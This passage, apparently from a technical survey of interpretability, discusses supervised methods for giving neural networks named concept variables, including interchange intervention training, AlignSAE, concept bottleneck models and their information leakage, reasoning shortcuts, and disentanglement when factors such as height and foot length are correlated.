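| Ordinary, plus predicting each digit from its quarter | 0% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, plus new pictures made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |

The method in the second row resembles the usual way of supervising a concept, and it didn't help. But this is limited evidence about whether the network uses the concept, because the networks in the first two rows passed about 89% of swaps on the training pictures. Their low test scores mostly reflect a failure on unfamiliar pictures. Interchange training also depended on moving values between quarters. Without those moves, test accuracy fell to 0.09%, probably because the network never had to handle the missing combinations.

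A language task shows more clearly that a network can give right answers without the right internal structure. The language model BERT had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The assigned variable was the relation between parts of the two sentences, for example that "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread". After training on extra sentences made with the same program, BERT answered perfectly but failed most swaps. With interchange training, it scored nearly 100% on both answers and swaps when Geiger and colleagues placed the variable in the sixth layer or later.

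The choice of layer also mattered in the digit task, where layers close to the output didn't work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies the method to patients with diabetes and likewise warns that different assignments can give different results. The method can also fail on harder tasks. In a third test, a network had to follow written commands in a grid world. When the commands required movements in a new direction or of a new length, even the best version passed only 8–12% of swaps.

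### The parts nobody assigned

Interchange training never swaps the parts of the network that have no assigned variable. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) showed in *InterpBench* that these parts can still take part in the computation. In the addition example, suppose two extra units hold $a$ and $-a$, and the network adds both to its answer. They cancel in every ordinary run and in every swap of $S$, so the loss is zero. But replacing only one of them with its value from another input changes the answer.

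Their strict version of the method also swaps unassigned parts and penalises any change in the output, so every variable the program needs, including $c$, must have its own assigned part of the network. Gupta and colleagues compared the two versions on 16 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models), each trained to run one simple program. Unassigned parts often affected the output with the original method but had little effect with the strict version. However, an unassigned part may still add the same constant to every answer, and the penalty only covers inputs like those in training.

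Strict training sometimes fails, even at this scale. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026) tried it on 30 further combinations of model and task and kept only the 8 in which the trained network passed a check that it reproduced the program.

### Named features in a sparse autoencoder

Another approach leaves a trained model unchanged and trains a separate network with named variables on its internal states. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this with a sparse autoencoder. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on biographies of 1,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. Then they froze the model and trained an autoencoder with 10,000 free features and six named ones. Each named feature stands for one kind of fact that a question can be about, such as "university".

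The autoencoder first learned to reconstruct GPT-2's states without labels. In a second stage, three more losses

- rewarded it when the right named feature was the most active one,
- penalised correlation between named and free features, and
- trained a small predictor to guess the start of the answer from the named feature.

Features in ordinary sparse autoencoders can change with the random seed, but here the labels determine which feature belongs to which concept. In GPT-2's layer 6, the right feature was the most active one for every test question with familiar wording, and for 91.2% of questions with new wording.

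Yang and colleagues measured how widely each concept $c$ was spread over the features with

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k B_{c,k}\log B_{c,k}\Big),$$

where $B_{c,k}$ is feature $k$'s share of the total activity for that concept. The result is 1 if a single feature has all the activity and 4 if four features share it equally. It was about 1 for AlignSAE from the middle layers onward, compared with hundreds to thousands for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The published formula counts only the named features, so AlignSAE's score couldn't exceed 6 even if the free features also responded to the concept.

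The researchers then tested control. They asked about one fact, such as a birth date, while adding the direction of another named feature, such as "university", to GPT-2's internal state. The test counted as a success if the model named that person's university. The success rate in layer 6 was 54% at strength 1, 84.7% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. (The paper's abstract gives 94.8%, but its detailed results give 84.7%.)

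Control was harder to achieve than correct labelling. Without the penalty on correlation, the right feature was still the most active for 68.9% of questions with new wording, compared with 16.7% expected by chance, but at most 4.6% of swaps succeeded. A second task used 20 relations between people and questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The right feature was always the most active at both steps, yet only 7.86% of swaps succeeded, compared with at most 2.7% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model spreads this computation over many positions in the text, so changing the model's state at a single position isn't enough.

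They also trained named features for 91 relations from a real database. The right feature was the most active one for 98.7% of training examples and 75.7% of new ones, but this test didn't measure control.

### Concepts as building blocks

*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) uses labels more directly, in place of an encoder that detects concepts. Each concept gets a block of ten learned numbers, which are the same for every example that contains the concept and zero for all others. A linear decoder learns to reconstruct the network's internal states from these blocks.

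They trained it on about 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a model that generates pictures from text. The states were the vectors that Stable Diffusion computes from a prompt. To change a character's hair from brown to blond, they replaced the block for brown hair with the block for blond hair, decoded the result and gave it to the picture generator. This worked even for combinations of concepts that never occurred together in training. They checked more than 50 edited pictures, and the hair colour was right in all of them.

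The edits sometimes changed other parts of the picture too, and El Harzli and colleagues note that hair colour may be an easy case. Without an encoder, a person has to state which concepts a prompt contains. The reconstruction also acts as a bottleneck, because two prompts with the same list of concepts get the same reconstructed vectors even if their wording differs.

### Training on sets of synonyms

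A language model normally learns to predict the exact next token, even where another word would mean the same. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, treat a concept as a set of words that are interchangeable in a given context, and train the model to predict any word in the set. If $T^*$ is the set and $S$ is the preceding text, the loss is

$$-\log\sum_{t\in T^*}p(t\mid S).$$

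Suppose the next word in "this sticker can be ..." is "placed", and the model gives probabilities of 0.20 to "placed", 0.15 to "attached" and 0.10 to "put". The ordinary loss is $-\log 0.20 = 1.61$, while the loss for the set of all three words uses their total probability and is $-\log 0.45 = 0.80$. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much each loss counts. The synonyms come from the model's 100 most likely next tokens, filtered by their similarity to the original word or by a version of the model trained to follow instructions.

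Zhang and colleagues trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on about 2 million tokens each. The models' internal states agreed better with human judgements of sentence similarity than those of models trained on single tokens or on random sets of words. The models also did better on questions about scientific knowledge, but not on questions requiring common sense. Compared with models trained on the same text in the ordinary way, they predicted nouns, verbs and adjectives better but text as a whole slightly worse.

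The method covers only nouns, verbs and adjectives that are a single token, and the training texts were at most 256 tokens long. It also doesn't assign concepts to particular places in the network, so although the states may become more like human concepts overall, nobody can look up a variable called "placing".

### Does the model have to use the variable?

| Method | Does the output have to depend on the named variable? |
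|---|---|
| Concept whitening | No, later layers can ignore the axis |
| Interchange intervention training | Yes, if the loss is zero, though unassigned parts can also play a role |
| Strict interchange intervention training | Yes, and changing an unassigned part must not change the answer |
| AlignSAE | No, GPT-2 normally runs without the autoencoder |
| Supervised sparse autoencoder without an encoder | Only when the generator works from the reconstructed prompt |
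| Training on synonym sets | There is no named variable |

Only interchange training requires the network to use the named concepts while leaving other paths open, and it needs a program that gives the right answer after every swap. Such a program is easy to write for addition and possible to write for sentences built from a fixed pattern. For ordinary text, nobody has a program that determines what the next word should be after someone changes a variable for, say, sarcasm. The swaps in AlignSAE have a similar requirement, because the researchers could score them only by inventing every person and knowing all six facts.

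## Does a variable trained on a concept's labels carry that concept and nothing else?

Training on labels pushes a concept's variable to match them but does little to keep other information out. This extra information is called "leakage", and researchers have found it in most kinds of concept bottleneck model. A network can also give the right outputs using concepts that don't mean what their names suggest, which is called a "shortcut".

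### How a probability can hold extra information

Suppose a bottleneck model has only one named concept, "large", and must output whether a ball is red or blue. Size gives no information about colour here, so a model that used only size would have to guess. People labelled half of the medium-sized balls "large", so the best prediction for these is 0.5, but the concept part of the network could output 0.51 for red ones and 0.49 for blue ones. A person reading either number would conclude that the model can't tell whether the ball is large. But the output part can take this number, $p$, and compute $400\times(p-0.5)$, which is +4 for red balls and −4 for blue ones, then convert the result into a probability of 0.98 or 0.02 that the ball is red.

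Joint training encourages this because it minimises $L_Y + \lambda L_C$, the output loss plus a weighted concept loss. For the medium balls, the average concept loss rises only from 0.6931 to 0.6933, while the output loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02, so the total loss is lower unless $\lambda$ is above about 3,000. Even a larger $\lambda$ wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the network could make the difference between the two values ten times smaller and the output weight ten times larger. The output would stay the same, and the extra concept loss would be about a hundred times smaller. In practice, noise and limits on the weights prevent the network from using arbitrarily small differences.

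### The first experiments

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They trained models with one named concept at a time and compared each with a predictor given that concept's true value. The table gives the root mean square error in the arthritis grade.

| Model | One concept (lowest to highest error) | All ten concepts |
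|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a model with one concept did almost as well as a model with all ten, so its single variable must have carried much more than that concept. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only safe option. They considered the sequential models similar to the predictor given the true values, although the sequential models had slightly lower error for nine of the ten concepts.

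Sequential training removes the incentive described above, because the concept part is finished before the output part starts training. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage occurs anyway. The model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". None of the pictures showed a 4 or a 5, so the true concept labels were useless. Accuracy should therefore have been 50%, but the sequentially trained model reached 69%.

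This happens because a predicted probability depends on how far a picture is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, and this resemblance helps distinguish odd from even digits. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same effect geometrically, as reducing pictures to a few concept scores while preserving some of the structure of the original data. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries between pictures, preserved much of this structure.

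In another test, the output was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had named concepts for the signs of only two of them. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example, so 0.5 is chance. The best possible AUC using only the true signs of those two numbers is 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept variables also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUC of about 0.75.

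### Evidence from the wrong part of the picture

Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a prediction, to check whether variables named after parts of a bird depend on those parts. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training, so the output loss can't be the only cause.

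*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar results with another saliency method. The saliency maps often highlighted the bird's eye regardless of the concept, and concepts with similar predicted values often had similar maps. The maps rarely matched the part that the concept named, though one map for a dagger-shaped bill did.

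Saliency maps can be unreliable, and Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing methods may not suit bottleneck models. Covering the relevant part of the picture is a more direct test. According to Sinha and Zhang, Raman and colleagues did this and found that models still made predictions about concepts whose evidence was completely hidden.

The species-wide bird labels are a likely cause, because any feature that identifies the species also predicts its wing label. Nothing in training favours evidence from the wing over evidence from the eye or body shape. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) warns that without tests on data labelled picture by picture, people may wrongly blame the bottleneck design.

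### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy is a poor measure of leakage, since 0.97 and 0.99 both count as "present". Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, instead measure how much more information the predicted concept carries about the output than the true concept does:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

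$\hat c_i$ is the predicted concept, $c_i$ the true one, $y$ the correct output, $I$ mutual information, $H$ entropy, and CTL concepts-task leakage. For the medium balls, the true label "large" carries no information about colour and the predicted probability carries a full bit, so the score is 1. In principle, it would still be 1 if the two probabilities differed by only a millionth. A companion score, interconcept leakage (ICL), is the same comparison for the information two concepts carry about each other.

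Two equally accurate models can leak very different amounts. On a set of computer-drawn shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that both predicted practically every concept and output correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with true ones, one model stayed accurate, but the other scored 67 percentage points lower than an output part trained on true concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so CTL is a useful but imperfect predictor of whether corrections will work.

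Leakage generally fell as concept supervision increased, but it never reached zero in models that passed on probabilities or logits. It was higher for logits, which can carry more extra information. Leakage also increased when concepts were missing or when the output part of the model was too simple for the task.

By contrast, in concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector, stronger supervision made each vector more informative about other concepts as well as its own. On two datasets, the vector for a concept's correct value also carried more information about the correct output than the vector for its incorrect value. Correcting a concept selects the vector for the correct value, so the output can improve partly because of leakage. Improvement after corrections is therefore weak evidence that embedding models are free of leakage.

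*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both scores to four designs:

| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These results come from one training run per design. The energy-based model looks best, but it predicts the output from the image rather than from its concepts, so training does little to push extra information into its concept variables. Low leakage doesn't show that the output depends on the named concepts.

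CTL can also miss leakage when a variable loses some information about its own concept and gains the same amount about the output from elsewhere, because the two changes cancel. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids this by measuring $I(y;\hat c\mid c)$, the information about the output that the predicted concepts add beyond the true ones. Debole and colleagues use a simpler check. They take the concepts least related to the output, train one classifier on the true values and another on the predicted values, and count any advantage of the predicted values as leakage.

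### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A driving system that has to stop for red lights and pedestrians can mistake every pedestrian for a red light and still stop whenever it should. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies such reasoning shortcuts, in which a model gives correct outputs through concepts with unintended meanings. A shortcut can make a concept's reading wrong, whereas leakage can add extra information to a correct reading.

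Suppose a network sees two handwritten digits, each a 0, 1 or 2. It reads both with the same concept network, and a fixed rule reports whether their sum is odd. Nobody has labelled the digits themselves. All of these readings give the right answer for every pair:

| Digit in the picture | Correct reading | Shortcut A | Shortcut B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

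For a 1 and a 2, the true sum is 3. Shortcut A gives 1 + 0 and shortcut B gives 0 + 1, and both sums are odd, like the true sum. Neither shortcut would work if the network had to output the sum instead of whether it is odd or even. The readings for two pictures of a 2 would then have to add up to 4, so each reading would have to be 2, and the same argument applies to the other digits.

Experiments with all ten digits support this. A bottleneck model trained without concept labels to predict the sum of the digits scored 0.99 out of 1 on reading the digits. When trained to predict only whether the sum was odd, it scored 0.09 on the digits but 0.90 on the answers. A model with the correct rule built in scored higher on the digits, but only 0.43.

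A network that also has to learn the rule has far more possible shortcuts. For digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned one. In one test, they left out all training pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A network can fit the remaining pairs by reading odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtracting the second from the first. This gives the wrong answer, −1, when an even digit is followed by an odd one.

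| Supervision | Score on familiar kinds of pairs | Score on the missing kind |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Answers and all digit labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Answers, all digit labels and examples of the rule | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Full concept labels can therefore make the concepts correct without making the network combine them correctly.

Bortolotti and colleagues also prove when shortcuts are impossible. They first count the pairs consisting of a concept reading and a rule that give the right answer for every combination of concepts in the training data, then subtract the pairs with the intended meaning. Their theorem requires that

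- each input determines its true concepts,
- the true concepts determine the answer,
- the output part is never more confident about a mixture of two readings that lead to different answers than about both readings separately, and
- the count of shortcuts is zero.

Any model that fits the data as well as possible then has the intended concepts, up to their order and a renaming of their values, and its output part correctly reverses the renaming. In symbols, if $g$ is the true concepts and $\beta^*$ the true rule, the learned reading $\alpha$ and rule $\beta$ satisfy

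$$\alpha(g) = \psi(P_\pi g), \qquad \beta(c) = \beta^*\big(P_\pi^{-1}\psi^{-1}(c)\big),$$

where $P_\pi$ reorders the concepts and $\psi$ renames the values of each one separately. Calculating the count requires a complete list of the true concepts, which exists for digits but not for ordinary photographs or text.

Training on several tasks that share the same concepts can remove shortcuts. If the network in the small example were also trained to output whether the sum is at least 3, both shortcuts would fail. Methods that need no extra labels helped less. Making the network reconstruct the picture or use its concept values more evenly didn't improve the concepts. Contrastive learning, which trains the network to treat altered versions of a picture alike, stopped it from merging different digits but didn't make it identify them correctly.

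### A formal definition of alignment

Marconato and colleagues define alignment as a relation between a network's variables and the concepts of a particular person. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor and useless in one for a patient, so the same variables can be aligned for one and not for the other. In the simplest case, where each human concept can change without affecting the others, a network variable $M_j$ is aligned if

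$$M_j = \mu_j\big(H_{\pi(j)}, N_j\big).$$

Here $H_{\pi(j)}$ is the one human concept assigned to the variable and $N_j$ is independent noise. The function $\mu_j$ must also be monotone on average.

To test whether a variable depends on only one factor, Marconato and colleagues imagine fixing that factor and changing all the others. They measure the largest effect on the variable, averaged over the values of the fixed factor:

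$$\mathbb{E}_{g_i}\Big[\max_{g_{-i}}\, d\Big(p\big(M_j \mid do(g_i)\big),\ p\big(M_j \mid do(g_i, g_{-i})\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The notation $do(g_i)$ means setting factor $i$ to the value $g_i$, $g_{-i}$ is the values of all other factors, and $d$ measures the difference between two distributions. The size variable is 1.00 for a small blue ball and 1.05 for a small red one. If both colours are equally common, its average for small balls is 1.025, and setting the colour moves it by 0.025. In a disentangled representation, this shift would be exactly 0. Because the test sets the factors directly, a correlation between colour and size in the data doesn't count against the variable.

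Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage is a failure of disentanglement, so aligned variables can't leak. But a variable can be free of leakage without being aligned, for example if it scrambles the order of the colours.

*GlanceNets* adds concept labels to a variational autoencoder to align its latent variables with the concepts. The network predicts the output only from the variables for the named concepts, and uses the remaining variables only to reconstruct the picture. These remaining variables can therefore encode details such as the background without directly affecting the output. The loss combines a term for disentanglement with a term for agreement with the concept labels, because the disentanglement term can't identify the right variables by itself.

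*GlanceNets* also detects pictures that differ too much from the training data, by checking whether the reconstruction is poor or the latent variables are far from those of every known class. This check is meant for cases like the parity test, where the concepts don't apply to any of the pictures. In such cases it stops the model from using leaked information, but it doesn't remove that information from the variables. Sinha and Zhang credit the design with preventing leakage, but not with responding well to corrections.

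### What the remedies fix and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to pass only yes-or-no values to the output part. Then 0.97 and 0.99 both become 1, and the difference between them disappears. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero when they combined such values with independent training. Rounding alone is less reliable. In the example with medium balls, 0.51 becomes 1 and 0.49 becomes 0, so the colour still gets through. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts could preserve more information about the digits than one might expect.

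Accuracy drops only slightly if the concepts cover the task well. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compared output accuracy for probabilities and yes-or-no values, and added a third design. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard collections of small photographs.

| Dataset | Probabilities | Yes-or-no values | Yes-or-no values with latent classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 58.3% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
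| Birds | 67.5% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3% | 38.0% | 40.0% |

The third design learns a set of latent classes, each with a typical combination of concepts, such as black wings and a black body. It estimates which classes fit a picture and predicts the concepts from them. Correcting one concept changes how likely each class is, which updates the other concepts too. After five corrections, this model identified 96.9% of the birds, compared with 76.8% for the ordinary yes-or-no bottleneck. The bird result may make the design look better than it is, since the species-wide labels contain at most 200 different combinations and the model could use up to 200 classes.

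Independent training fits the output part to true concept values, so that part never learns to use leaked differences. But the concept variables can still contain these differences, and another predictor could use them.

Preventing leakage can also reduce accuracy when concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird models with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed variables identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about as accurately.

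Adding unnamed variables doesn't by itself stop the named ones from carrying other information. Mahinpei and colleagues added one to their model with two known signs, hoping it would learn the missing third sign. It didn't learn that sign consistently, and sometimes it contained information about the two named concepts instead. Concept whitening also failed to prevent leakage in their tests, because it removes correlation but not all dependence. They recommend penalising mutual information directly if the concepts are independent. That would remove more of the dependence, but one variable could still mix several independent concepts.

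Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is acceptable, and even necessary, when the concept list is incomplete. On this view, leakage is "benign" if the extra information makes up for the missing concepts and the part of the representation that a correction changes still holds the information about the named concept. To encourage this, training also penalizes wrong outputs produced after all the named concepts are set to their true values. The penalty made models with many unnamed variables respond well to corrections. For one model type, it increased training time by about 10%.

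For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five variables with the largest output weights in the leaky model and in the independently trained one. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same. The overlap was 4.5 for two independently trained models with different random seeds, and 2.0 without the extra penalty. This is good evidence that the leaky model used its named concepts in much the same way as the independently trained one. But the comparison leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights, which the accuracy gain of 26 percentage points suggests was large.

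In an example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment using named concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If information about the spread leaks into the variable for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade may also change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade. Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty is meant to prevent this by keeping the two kinds of information apart. Even if it succeeds, the doctor can't tell from the named concepts that the recommendation depends on whether the cancer has spread.

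## What happens when human concepts are correlated?

Tall people tend to have large feet, so even a perfect variable for height carries some information about foot length. This makes leakage harder to define, because a variable should carry some information about correlated concepts. Correlation also causes trouble for methods that make a network's variables independent of each other, because on correlated data these methods favour variables that mix the human concepts.

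### Height and foot length

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, use height and foot length as their main example. Suppose that both follow bell curves, that we measure each in standard deviations from its average, and that their correlation is 0.8. From height $h$ and foot length $f$ we can form two other variables:

$$\text{overall size} = \frac{h+f}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \text{relative foot size} = \frac{f-h}{\sqrt2}.$$

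Overall size and relative foot size have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and a correlation of zero. They jointly follow a bell curve, so zero correlation means they are independent. A model that requires independent variables can therefore describe the population exactly by using these two. If it uses height and foot length instead, it predicts that 50% of people are above average on one measure and below average on the other, when the true figure is about 20%.

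The best model with independent variables for height and foot length gets each distribution right separately and ignores the correlation $\rho$. Its average loss in log-probability per example is

$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2) = -\tfrac12\ln(1-0.64) \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

This model gives a typical person only about 60% of the probability that the mixed model does. The loss would be 0.14 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.16 nats at 0.95.

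Träuble and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a model's prior treats its variables as independent, but the true factors are dependent, and some smooth map with a smooth inverse turns the factors' distribution into the prior. Then no disentangled model can match the data distribution exactly, but some entangled model can. This is a stronger result than the impossibility theorem, which implies only that disentangled and entangled models can fit equally well when the factors are independent. Disentangled models fit worse here because of the independent prior. A model that allowed its variables to be correlated could use height and foot length without fitting the data any worse.

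### What the models learned

Half a nat is a small incentive, so other biases in training might outweigh it. Träuble and colleagues therefore trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without supervision. They used the same six types of variational autoencoder as the 2019 study by Locatello and colleagues, and standard image datasets with known factors. In each dataset they made one factor follow another, with bell-curve noise whose spread $\sigma$ was 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 of the factor's range. A smaller spread means a stronger correlation.

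The table shows how strongly two factors share variables. The researchers first measured how important each variable was for predicting each factor. The score is the highest importance threshold that at least one variable meets for both factors.

| Correlated pair | $\sigma=0.2$ | $\sigma=0.4$ | $\sigma=0.7$ | No correlation | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
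| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two movements of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect was large on Shapes3D and small on the other two datasets. Among the 180 Shapes3D models trained with the strongest correlation, even the one with the best DCI score mixed size and angle. One of its variables tracked the two factors rising together, and another tracked small departures from that pattern, much like overall size and relative foot size. The model separated the other factors well, so a score averaged over all factors could hide the problem.

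The researchers corrected much of the mixing with a few labels. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the two correlated factors from the two mixed variables, then replaced the variables with the predictions. With 100 labels, the score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the next strongest. With 10,000 labels, the score at the strongest correlation was still 0.15. This method can fail when the mixture is spread over more than two variables, or when a factor such as colour has no natural order.

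Training on pairs of pictures that differ in a single factor worked better, and often gave a perfect DCI score however strong the correlation was. The pairs still followed the correlation, so a correlated factor usually changed only slightly within a pair. But such pairs can be hard to find. For example, it would be hard to find photographs of two people who differ only in foot length.

### Full labels and independent variables

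*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) shows that when concepts are correlated, training variables to match their labels conflicts with requiring the variables to be independent. This holds even with full labels for both concepts, which determine what each variable should mean. In the paper's simplest example, a linear model estimates two factors from a noisy measurement of each. The table restates this example for height and foot length, where $h'$ and $f'$ are the measurements.

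| Training | Estimate of height | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | $0.81h' + 0.14f'$ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Labels, and variables share no information | $1.07h' - 0.46f'$ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Labels, and variables are conditionally independent | proportional to $h'$ | 90.9% | 90.9% |

When trained with labels alone, the model uses foot length to compensate for noise in the height measurement. This helps as long as tall people have large feet, but makes the estimates worse once they no longer do. So even full labels don't separate the concepts. If training also requires the variables to share no information, the model has to subtract foot length from height to remove the correlation, which makes the estimates much worse even on data like the training data.

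No network can avoid this conflict. If one variable gave height exactly and another gave foot length exactly, each would predict the other at least as well as height predicts foot length. Funke and colleagues state that if two concepts share information ($I(s_1;s_2)>0$) but their variables share none ($I(z_1;z_2)=0$), then at least one variable lacks some information about its own concept. This is why Mahinpei and colleagues recommended penalising mutual information only for independent concepts. The problem matters for large models too, since the training of Steerling-8B, a language model described later, includes an independence loss.

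Funke and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, in which the variables must be independent among examples with the same value of a concept:

$$I(z_1;z_2\mid s_1)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(z_1;z_2\mid s_2)=0.$$

Among people who are 170 centimetres tall, a clean height variable has the same value for everyone, so it can't predict foot length and passes the test. The mixed code, which uses overall size and relative foot size, fails because both variables still vary with foot length, so each predicts the other. Under this requirement, a height variable may predict foot length only as well as height itself does.

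To train a network this way, they use shuffled codes and a second network, much as FactorVAE does, but shuffle only among examples that share the value of one concept. The method needs concepts with separate values, such as yes or no, and requires more computation as the number of concepts and values grows.

They tested it on photographs of celebrities, chosen so that "male" and "smiling" had a correlation of 0.8. A network trained only on labels got 49% of the rare unsmiling men wrong, compared with 25% for the network with conditional independence. The test data was like the training data, so a correlation can harm a minority of cases even if it never changes. But in the linear example, ignoring a correlation that still held lowered accuracy by a percentage point. Someone therefore has to decide which correlations a network should ignore. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and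 Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) treats this decision as a choice between four levels of constraint, and proves how they rank by how strongly the variables depend on the labels.

### Requiring every combination to be possible

Another approach drops independence and asks only that every combination of values can occur, however rarely. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, give the example of cows, which usually stand on grass, and camels, which usually stand on sand. A cow on sand is unusual but possible. The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur, and it is factorised if

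$$\mathcal S(p(z)) = \mathcal S(p(z_1))\times\cdots\times\mathcal S(p(z_k)).$$

If height and foot length have this property, a plot of all possible people fills a rectangle, with most of them near the diagonal. With units that make the rectangle a square, plotting overall size against relative foot size instead gives a diamond. The largest overall size then occurs only with a relative foot size of zero. Some combinations of these two variables are therefore impossible, so a code that uses them lacks the property.

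During training, the method takes a batch of examples and forms every combination of two variables' values. It measures the distance from each combination to the nearest real example, and the penalty is the largest of these distances. Suppose a batch has only the codes (0, 0) and (1, 1). The combination (0, 1) is at distance 1 from both, so the penalty is 1. Adding one example each at (0, 1) and (1, 0) reduces the penalty to zero, even if a thousand others remain at (0, 0) and (1, 1). But a combination too rare to appear in a batch still counts as missing.

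Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models without labels and tested them on data without correlations. The table gives median DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D.

| Method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One factor correlated with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Beta-VAE with the support penalty | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

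The penalty helped in every case, but the models still became much more entangled as correlations were added. On the other two datasets, the plain beta-VAE scored only 0.32 and 0.26 even without correlation. This may explain why Träuble and colleagues saw little effect there, since the factors were never well separated. The impossibility theorem still applies with the penalty, because the map in the theorem's proof maps a square onto itself.

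*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a smaller decline on Shapes3D. Its DCI score fell from 0.84 to 0.80 when three pairs of factors were correlated, though each figure comes from just three runs. The method looks for factors that still produce valid results when the network recombines them according to fixed rules.

Factorised support is the wrong assumption when some combinations of concepts never occur. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) derives factorised support from a causal argument, in which a hidden common cause makes two factors correlated without either affecting the other. The argument requires that the common cause can change how often combinations occur, but not which ones are possible. Age is a common cause of height and foot length that doesn't meet this requirement. Nobody is 80 centimetres tall with feet 30 centimetres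 long, so once the data include small children as well as adults, the true concepts themselves don't have factorised support.

Physical laws can have the same effect. If a circuit's current ranges from 1 to 2 amperes and its resistance from 1 to 2 ohms, the voltage ranges from 1 to 4 volts, but 4 volts never occurs at 1 ampere. A network with correct variables for current and voltage would have to distort them to satisfy the penalty. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that requiring every combination of many factors to occur may be too strong, and require it only for pairs. Current and voltage are such a pair, so the weaker requirement still causes the problem in this circuit.

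### Correlations hidden inside a label

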